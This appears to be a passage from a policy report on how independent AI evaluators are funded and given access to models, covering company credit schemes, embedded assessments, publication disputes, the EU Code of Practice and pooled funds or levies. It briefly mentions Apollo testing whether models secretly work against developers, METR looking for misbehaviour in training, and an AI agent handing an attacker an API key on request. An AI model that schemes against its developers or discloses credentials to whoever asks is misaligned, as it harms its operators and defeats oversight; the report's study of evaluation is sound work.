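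New models come out faster than credits arrive. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. A university group that applied in July for credits to run follow-up tests would have received a decision in September and the credits in October or November, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic reviews applications to its External Researcher Access Program on the first Monday of each month, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). It gives $1,000, or occasionally more, for work on safety topics that it considers high priority. It receives thousands of applications a month and replies only to the successful ones. Recipients can use Anthropic's publicly available models but not unreleased ones, and the programme excludes countries where Claude is not available.

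Google offers research credits for its cloud and an academic programme for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Cloud credits mainly pay for machine time, so they suit evaluators who test open-weight models. The table gives the terms of the main schemes. The terms for the cloud companies come from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and date from December 2025.

| Scheme | What it gives | Length and renewal |
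|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months; no renewal |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Tied to a project; new application needed |
| Google cloud credits and Gemma programme | Mainly machine time | Credits expire each cycle; recipients compete again |
| Microsoft Azure credits | Machine time | Length of the agreement; new application needed |
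| Amazon (AWS) research credits | Machine time | 12-month cycles; recipients compete again |
| Oracle for Research | Machine time | Tied to a project |

Adan and colleagues correctly found that none of the schemes renews automatically. Their finding that no commercial provider publishes rules on what recipients may publish seems too broad, because OpenAI asks applicants to read its "sharing & publication policy" before they apply. By contrast, the Lacuna Fund, a philanthropic fund that supported one of the African projects, openly requires its recipients to release their data and results.

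### What $1,000 buys

A $1,000 grant would cover a tenth of the $10,000 evaluation in the earlier example, or roughly one typical agent's run through the eight benchmarks on the Princeton-led leaderboard. OpenAI's own researchers each spend around $600 a day on tokens, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The grants are therefore useful for student projects and pilot studies, but too small to test a new model thoroughly.

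Anthropic gives larger amounts to people who work more closely with it or do other kinds of research. Its fellows, who do safety research closely mentored by its staff, get about $15,000 a month for compute. Scientists could receive up to $20,000 in API credits from its AI for Science Program, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Neither program is meant for people who test Anthropic's models from outside.

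Established evaluators usually get tokens by agreement, without applying to these schemes. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its third-party assessors either payment or help with the cost of using its models, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results.

### How a provider can influence an evaluator

A company that gives credits chooses who gets them, can see what a known account sends, and can end access.

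Anthropic can reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain its decisions. This is hard to avoid with so many applicants, since giving $1,000 to each of 3,000 applicants a month would cost $36 million a year at list prices. But outsiders can't tell whether the company's critics are less likely to be approved than its supporters, and the company learns from the applications who plans to test what before testing begins.

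A company's choices can also affect which models evaluators study. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports, each on one or more models. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. This fits the worry that evaluators will concentrate on companies that help them, though OpenAI and Anthropic also make many of the models that most need testing.

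One risk of letting a company see an evaluator's queries is that secret test questions end up in its training data. Suppose a model could really solve half of an evaluator's 100 tasks, but its developer had trained it on the solutions to 30 of them. Its expected score would rise from 50 to 65 per cent (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100), and readers would probably mistake the increase for progress. The evaluator could check for this by keeping 50 tasks back until the next model and comparing that model's scores on the two halves. With five runs per task, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, so the check would catch a company that had trained on most of the old tasks but could easily miss one that had trained on 30 per cent of them.

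At least one credit scheme, Anthropic's AI for Science Program, has recipients grant the company a perpetual licence to train models on everything they send and receive using the credits, according to its February 2026 rules. A biologist who used these credits to try out a secret test would therefore give Anthropic the right to train on it. The terms Anthropic lists for its External Researcher Access Program contain no such licence. OpenAI has offered "zero-data retention" for some tests of unreleased models, meaning it doesn't keep the queries.

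A company that is allowed to train on test questions has not necessarily done so to raise a score. OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems and solutions, but it got them through its agreement with Epoch AI, not from the queries of someone using its credits.

The other risk is that a company could recognise an evaluator's account and give it special treatment, such as a more cautious version of the model than customers get or more computing power for each answer. Anthropic already labels some accounts for a legitimate reason, to exempt approved researchers from parts of its usage policy. A similar label could trigger hidden changes to the model, though Anthropic is not known to have done this. An evaluator can check for special treatment by repeating part of the test through an ordinary account, as described earlier.

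Public funding alone would not remove either risk, because an evaluator who pays with public money still sends the questions to the company's machines. A pool could prevent special treatment only if its accounts looked like those of ordinary customers, and it could protect secret questions only by negotiating a promise from the company to delete them or not to train on them.

The clearest documented case of a company ending access involved a rival, not an outside evaluator. In 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's use of Claude, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the release of GPT-5, while OpenAI said that its use of Claude was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for evaluation and safety work. A public pool of credits couldn't prevent a cut-off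 like this, because the dispute was about the terms of use, not who had paid.

### Usage policies and the safe harbour proposal

Credits do not permit researchers to break a company's rules. Anthropic takes action when more than a certain share of an organisation's prompts violate Anthropic's policy. This disadvantages small evaluators that specialise in testing safeguards. If such an evaluator sends 10,000 prompts and 4,000 ask for forbidden help, its violation rate is 40 per cent. A large business that sent the same 4,000 among a million prompts would have a rate of 0.4 per cent.

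Anthropic also advises research programmes with many members to share one account. But it measures violations for the whole organisation, so everyone could lose access because of one member's attacks on the model. The administrator of a pool would do better to ask for separate accounts.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and protect them from losing their accounts.

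Anthropic's and OpenAI's credit schemes fall well short of this. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, which Anthropic may refuse. This is least useful to a critic who knows nobody at the company. Others can apply to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding ways round its models' safeguards. OpenAI invites safety researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake, but by then their work has already stopped.

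### Anthropic's three tiers

In the autumn of 2026, both companies began to let some evaluators work inside. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. As Reuters reported, it is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Investigations of narrow questions | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
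| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but it can't veto what METR concludes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can challenge the redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

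SecureBio has much weaker terms. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's own policy, described earlier, does not let developers remove results because they are unfavourable. The approval requirement is compatible with this policy only if Anthropic withholds approval for other reasons, such as confidentiality. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

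Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
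| Goodfire | Study models' internals during training to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) | One training run; scope of a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

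Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

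Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

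The critics are right that this is not employee-level access, since it is a six-week pilot with a list of approved staff. Even so, the assessors will see things that no customer can buy. Apollo can consult training data, code and intermediate versions of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected, and OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is less extensive than the one METR had proposed.

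### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But the Reuters report *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people who said that both companies were still asking for strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. It told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

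OpenAI's contracts had given it more control than that. Excerpts it published in November 2025 require a company testing an unreleased model to get written approval before publishing anything and to treat the model's outputs as confidential. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on OpenAI's publicly released models. Evaluators may therefore learn less from testing a released model but have more freedom to publish.

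Apollo's new terms are a compromise. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not necessarily how serious it was.

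Talking to employees may also be harder than the written terms suggest. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing information improperly, in the context of work with outside evaluators. They dispute its account and regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, though the dispute means they are not neutral judges of those terms. Mowshowitz suggests that the dismissals could make other employees afraid to speak openly, which could happen even if the dismissals were fair.

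The best evidence that access can affect a report comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting. Another source of tokens would not have removed this pressure to protect future access.

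### Who pays for embedded work

METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, so its donors presumably pay the six people at Anthropic. They would cost $1.2 million a year at the illustrative $200,000 per person used earlier. Anthropic provides their equipment and office space. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR free tokens.

OpenAI is giving Apollo and Transluce the tools and compute for their tests. It is less clear who pays their staff. Apollo generally charges its clients market rates, and at $200,000 a year per person, its team of six would cost $400,000 for four months. Transluce raises money from several sources and has a one-year fundraising target of $11 million, but OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors, so it could be funding part of the pilot. It is also unclear from public accounts whether Anthropic is paying SecureBio or Faculty.

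A public fund could pay these salaries, which would remove any need for fees from the companies. It could help much less with the compute, because unreleased models run on machines that the developer controls.

### The companies' case for control

The companies' main concern is that evaluators could take valuable secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such precautions are reasonable for people who can see training code. A company also has good reason to hide details that would help someone misuse a model.

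Companies also have practical reasons to choose their evaluators. Untested organisations may misread what they see or handle dangerous material carelessly, and supervising them takes staff time. Anthropic says it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement a company's internal work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems in depth.

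Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few other organisations have the infrastructure and expertise for this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. It adopted some of the changes they recommended. A larger compute grant might have let an evaluator that already had the expertise attempt the experiment itself.

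These are good arguments for vetting people and redacting specific secrets, but much weaker ones for approving conclusions or choosing which employees an evaluator can interview. However, a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, such as how a company trains a model that later misbehaves. METR's right to challenge redactions in public is a sensible answer because it protects the secret but discourages Anthropic from using secrecy as an excuse.

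### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns some of this voluntary help into a commitment for companies that sign it. Measure 3.5 of its safety and security chapter covers monitoring models after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of their models, including versions with minimal safeguards. They can provide access through an API, on the company's premises, by supplying hardware, or by releasing the model for download. The requirement doesn't apply to a model if equally safe ones are already available.

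The measure also addresses all three ways a provider can influence an evaluator. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and must not train on evaluators' queries or the model's answers without explicit consent. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against people who test and publish in good faith. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting the model or endangering the public, handle sensitive data responsibly, not use their findings as a threat, and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy must allow publication within 30 business days unless a serious risk justifies a longer delay.

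This is close to the safe harbour researchers asked for in 2024, but it binds only companies that sign the Code and make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most powerful ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

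The wording also lets the companies write the selection criteria, and it does not specify how many evaluators would be "sufficient". It is unclear whether a clause in a credit scheme's terms, such as the training licence in Anthropic's science programme, would count as explicit consent.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program would not satisfy the measure on its own, because it excludes non-public models and doesn't exempt researchers from the usage policy. If companies apply the measure generously, the evaluators they choose will get free use of model versions that no pool could buy, and will need public money mainly for salaries. Other evaluators will still have to buy tokens or apply for credits $1,000 at a time.

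## Pooled funds and levies

A pool puts an administrator between those who fund evaluations and those who carry them out. Small evaluators would not have to apply to each company separately, and companies would have fewer ways to reward or punish the people who test their models.

### What an administrator changes

In a pool, the administrator decides who gets support, how much they get and whether to renew it. A company can still stop contributing, but that is an imprecise way to punish a critic. Suppose ten companies contribute equally to a cash pool and one leaves over a report it dislikes. If the administrator spreads the loss evenly, every evaluator in the pool loses a tenth of its award, whether or not it had anything to do with the report.

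Evaluators lose this protection if contributors can earmark money for particular recipients, vote on awards or appoint the administrator. A company without these powers still controls access to its own models.

### Cash, credits and machine time

Cash protects evaluators much better than donated credits do, because one company's credits can't buy another company's tokens. Suppose six companies each contribute $1 million and one then withdraws its share. If the pool is cash, the administrator still has $5 million and could spend all of it on testing that company's models. If the pool is credits, evaluators still have $5 million worth, but can't use any of it on those models.

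Companies may be more generous with credits, though, because credits cost them less than their list price. If a company spends 40 cents to supply tokens it sells for a dollar, giving away $1 million in credits costs it $400,000.

AVERI, an auditing nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has assembled something like its own credit pool. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). With six donors, AVERI could continue most of its work if one withdrew. But no independent administrator distributes the credits, so any donor could still withdraw its credits from AVERI alone. Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind,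 though that is less clear if DeepMind's credits count as payment in kind.

For open-weight models, a pool can supply computing time. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has offered safety researchers free use of its own cluster of AI chips. But someone has to maintain the machines, and unused computing time can't be saved for the next year.

A pool could also pay for shared testing software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends spending industry money on this but keeping that money out of the process that defines what "safe" means. That division is sensible, but testing software can also affect results. For example, changing the scaffold greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's games. Evaluators would therefore need to be able to inspect and change any software that AI companies had paid for.

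### The AI Safety Fund

The best-documented industry pool is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. Its contributors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. It gives cash to research projects, and evaluators compete with other safety researchers for the money.

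The fund accepted first-round applications by invitation only and gave $4 million to 12 recipients, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round was open to anyone eligible and drew more than 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 grantees, including Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI and three American universities, which received just over $5.2 million in total. The 23 awards across both rounds averaged about $400,000, enough for 40 of the $10,000 evaluations in the earlier example or two staff for a year.

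AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals on cyber security, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for up to a year and promised not to disqualify anyone for criticising the fund's contributors. AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for work on agents. Both calls required projects to study deployed versions of models, so grantees could not use the money for pre-release tests.

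The fund has paid for useful work, including grantee SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. But it was slow to make awards. Proposals for the cyber security call were due on 20 January 2025, and the Forum made the awards in November. A leading AI company releases a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so one company could have released about five models while applicants waited.

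A change of administrator may explain part of that delay. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. The Forum's six board members work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the fund no longer has an administrator independent of the companies that paid into it. There is no public evidence that this has affected an award, but an evaluator planning to criticise one of those companies would have reason to worry.

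The two rounds used about $9.2 million, which leaves at most about $2.8 million of the $12 million before administrative costs. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says that the rest will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects", which suggests the fund is more likely winding down than growing.

### Grants for compute from philanthropists and governments

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a $600,000 grant for compute directly, without an administrator. Twelve runs like ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra would use about 60 per cent of the grant at retail prices. Epoch AI discloses that Coefficient Giving gave it another $22.7 million in general support in October, about 38 times as much. Even an evaluator with a separate grant for compute evidently needs far more money for other things.

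A grant like this depends on a relationship with a large foundation, which a new evaluator or a university group may not have. A philanthropic pool could make smaller awards to many such groups, with a single application form and set of rules.

The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research led by Britain's AI Security Institute, brings several funders together but is only partly a pooled fund. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* applies to projects that the British government pays for, while other coalition members may use agreements with different terms. A researcher can therefore still depend on a single funder.

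### A levy on capital spending

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. As an example, they suggested 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow as companies built more. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators.

They put top companies' annual capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so the levy would raise $9.5 million to $50 million per company. They compared these amounts to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Capital spending has risen a lot since. The table applies the same rate to the companies' forecasts for 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) compiled in *Follow the CAPEX*.

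| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Levy at 0.05 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $97.5–102.5 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $67.5–72.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

Microsoft's share alone would be about seven times what the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. The total would also far exceed what evaluators currently spend. METR's $71 million in recent commitments, Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant and Transluce's one-year target of $11 million add up to about $105 million, and some of that money may have to last several years.

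The table overstates what the levy would raise, because the proposal covers only spending on general-purpose AI. The table also includes spending on Amazon's warehouses and on data centres that cloud companies build for customers with other uses. Even if only a third of the spending counted, the levy would raise at least $120 million a year.

Spending $360 million well would be hard. At an illustrative $200,000 per person, it would pay for 1,800 people, and METR has had trouble hiring a small fraction of that number. A levy of about 0.014 per cent on the full amount would raise $100 million. A legislature could start near that rate and increase it as more people learn to do the work.

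Capital spending is also a poor basis for the levy. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the companies that own the data centres would pay most of the levy on their behalf. Charging each developer for the compute it uses for AI, whether owned or rented, would be fairer and might make the fund's income steadier. In October, Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. That would have cost the fund $2.5 million for a reason unrelated to the need for evaluation.

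Koivula and Tlaie's proposal depends on voluntary contributions from companies. They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and that an independent nonprofit run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. That would also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources. As a precedent for independent administration, they cited the Meridian Institute, which had announced its closure the month before.

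### The proposal for a fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, with larger fees for companies whose models change often or are difficult to assess. A fund administrator would collect the fees and assign and pay evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern it, and a public body would approve its budget and fees.

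Evaluators would bid for each assignment by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed terms would check that the plans were technically adequate and the bidders secure and competent before comparing prices. The company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

The administrator would pay evaluators as they reached agreed milestones, and would not need to see their findings. This is a good way to keep the administrator from rewarding a particular result. But the last payment would also depend on whether the evaluator had followed its plan, which is hard to judge without reading the work. Someone else, probably the body that licenses the evaluators, would have to check that.

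Kalkar and colleagues divide the money into five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the assigned evaluations.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, investigations of incidents and second opinions, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
- Shared methods and new entrants get open, time-limited grants for training, reusable tests and better access.
- Public reporting covers the publication of combined results.
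- Administration covers the fund's own costs, including audits and appeals.

The reserve is especially useful because it could pay for back-checks like those in the Gujarat trial. No account is specifically for tokens or compute, so evaluators would presumably include those costs in their bids. The third account best suits outside evaluators that want to choose their own questions, but they might get little if assigned work used up most of the money.

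### Where the precedents separate payer and evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, which differ in how well they keep the payer away from the reviewer.

| Arrangement | What separates payer and reviewer | Where the separation fails |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting oversight board | Public companies and brokers must pay fees to a board that inspects auditors | Companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves |
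| US drug review | Drug companies must pay fees, and a government agency reviews their evidence | Companies run or commission most of the trials |
| Health Effects Institute | Committees independent of the sponsors judge research on air pollution | Sponsors can stop contributing |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust holds Meta's money and the board members' contracts | Meta is the only payer and decides whether to add more |
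| British "skilled person" reviews | A financial regulator can order a review and appoint the reviewer | The firm under review pays, and sometimes appoints the reviewer |
| International Accord on garment factories | Clothing brands pay into a common fund on a sliding scale | Brands choose whether to join |

The accounting board is the weakest precedent for a fund that pays evaluators, because its fees pay for supervising auditors, not for the audits. If Illinois copied it exactly, AI companies would continue to hire their own auditors, as the state's new law allows, and would also pay for a body to inspect the auditors' work. The inspections would be useful, but auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies that hire them.

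Drug review comes closer, since a company can't choose a friendlier agency. But Congress has to renew the fees companies pay every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. An AI fund that needed regular renewal would give companies a similar opportunity to bargain over how quickly or thoroughly evaluators worked.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which has separate committees for research and for review. A credit pool could similarly have one committee make awards and another judge disputed results.

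Meta put an initial $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust to cover six years, or about $21.7 million a year. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take that money back. Separate trustees must also agree before a board member's contract ends early. These terms protect the board well while the trust is full, but the board depends more on Meta's next contribution as the money runs down. A similar trust for AI evaluators would be safer if companies had to top it up well before it ran low.

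### Rules for a credit pool

A pool that supplies API credits needs rules that a cash grant to one evaluator may not.

**Eligibility.** Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to have a record of testing models and good internal security. Applying this to every award would exclude newcomers. The AI Safety Fund also accepted applicants without a record if their project was well defined, and encouraged them to name experienced advisers. A pool could give small awards on those terms and require a full security check only for large awards or dangerous tests.

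**Conflicts of interest.** Kalkar and colleagues recommend barring people from evaluating a company in which they or their close family own shares, and stopping evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. The second rule needs to define advice, because it is unclear whether the term covers work such as Epoch AI's paid projects for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, which included an audit of FrontierMath data. Excluding Epoch AI from the pool would waste its expertise, so the administrator could instead bar it from using pooled credits to test a company that had paid it in the past year.

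A one-year award covers about six releases from a leading company, too few for an evaluator who wants to follow a trend. Three-year awards would be better, provided the administrator already has the money. The administrator should hold cash and buy credits as evaluators need them, since some credits expire after 12 months. It should also avoid making evaluators pay first and claim the money back. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). A university can usually wait for the money, but a nonprofit with three employees may not be able to.

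**Publication.** The administrator should publish each award with its list price, the evaluator's plan and the date when results are due. Donated access can be priced. The *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, values OpenAI's donation of ChatGPT and Codex access at $120,000. Some results will need an exception to the deadline. One AI Safety Fund grantee wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons, and in December 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of the dangers of publishing them. Contributors should have no vote on such exceptions, because a company could call an embarrassing result dangerous.

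**Account privacy.** The administrator could open accounts under code numbers and keep the list of who uses them. The company would then know that an account belonged to the pool, but not which evaluator was using it. Evaluators would still need to repeat some tests through ordinary accounts, in case the company treats the pool's accounts differently. Tests of safeguards need accounts that the company has agreed to exempt, because it can't tell an unidentified evaluator asking for forbidden help from a criminal. The administrator needs to know how many tokens each account uses, but doesn't need to read the prompts or answers.

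**Key security.** An API key is a password that lets software use an account. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to METR's account for public models. An app written with AI had a flaw that switched off the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key and got it.

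METR (2026) reported in August that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, the same amount as Epoch AI's compute grant. METR didn't notice because it was used to heavy token use and frequent error messages, and it wasn't paying for the tokens. At the time, it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

A pool would be a more attractive target, because a thief with the master key could use up every evaluator's credits. The administrator should give each project its own key that expires when the project ends, and set a daily spending limit. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the same theft would have cost $42,000. Evaluators could ask for a higher limit before a large run.

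### If companies stop paying

Companies can let a voluntary pool run out of money without saying they oppose it. The AI Safety Fund got about $12 million from four of the industry's richest companies and four philanthropic donors, and it is now spending what is left. President Trump's voluntary accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to work with an outside evaluator, but CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that it is still unclear how those evaluators should be funded.

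Companies may also have less cash to spare. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Amazon's $110 million share of the levy would be tiny by comparison, but voluntary payments are easy to cut when investors are unhappy.

Koivula and Tlaie offer a more hopeful precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV safety inspection system. Those owners had their own boilers to protect, whereas if an AI model helps a criminal attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the company that built it. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want laws that would make developers liable for such harm, and insurance discounts for companies that accept outside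 assessment. Both would give companies a reason to keep contributing.

A cash reserve would also help a pool keep running when contributors leave. Suppose a pool receives $20 million a year from four equal contributors, spends all of it, and has $40 million in reserve. If one contributor leaves, the reserve can cover the $5 million gap for eight years. If all four leave, it lasts two years, enough time to finish current projects and look for other funders. Contributors would have to build the reserve at the start, when they are most enthusiastic.

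A compulsory fee is the strongest protection against companies leaving the fund, but a legislature can lower or abolish the fee. Companies that would have pressured evaluators may pressure legislators instead, though this is more visible than a company quietly declining to renew one evaluator's credits.

### If the administrator is captured

An administrator that controls most of the money for evaluation would have more power over evaluators than any one company now has through its credit scheme. An evaluator that OpenAI turns down can still apply to Anthropic, but one turned down by a single national pool may have nowhere else to apply.

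Established evaluators, like companies, could capture the administrator by persuading it to adopt standards that only they can meet. Its staff might also share one view of which risks matter, which is already a danger among donors. Keeping companies off the board wouldn't solve either problem. Many of the people qualified to judge an application have worked for an AI company or for an evaluator that is applying.

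Fixed terms, published reasons, a right of appeal and a lottery would all help. In a lottery, the administrator would publish a minimum standard, reject the applications that fell below it and draw lots among the rest. A biased administrator could still set the standard unfairly, but if 30 of 100 applications passed and there was money for 11, it couldn't choose which 11 won. Some excellent applications would lose to merely adequate ones, though an administrator could make this less common by making half the awards on merit and half by lot.

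Two or three pools with different funders would give rejected evaluators another chance. But each pool would have its own overheads, which can be a large part of a small organisation's budget. The Frontier Model Forum, which had revenue of $2 million to $3 million a year, spent between 35 and 42 per cent of its budget on administration in its last two financial years. Small pools could share the staff who manage accounts, keys and payments while keeping separate committees to choose evaluators.

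## National research clouds and what evaluators can run on them

The United States, Britain and the European Union already share public computers among researchers through national research clouds. These clouds have machines, application forms and review committees that a government could use to give evaluators computing time. But they exist mainly to help scientists and companies use AI, so evaluators have to follow rules written for another purpose.

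### From Stanford's proposal to the Operations Center

In 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI called for a "national research cloud" because academic researchers could no longer afford the computing and data that large companies had. Congress took up the idea in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which required the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to form a task force with the White House science office, according to NSF. The task force's final report, in January 2023, proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) costing $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion would have paid for computers, data and other resources, and the organisation running them would have received $55 million to $65 million a year.

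Congress did not provide that money. President Biden instead called for a pilot in an executive order, and NSF launched it in January 2024 with other federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. The pilot supported 35 projects in its first round and more than 400 teams by September 2025. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026.

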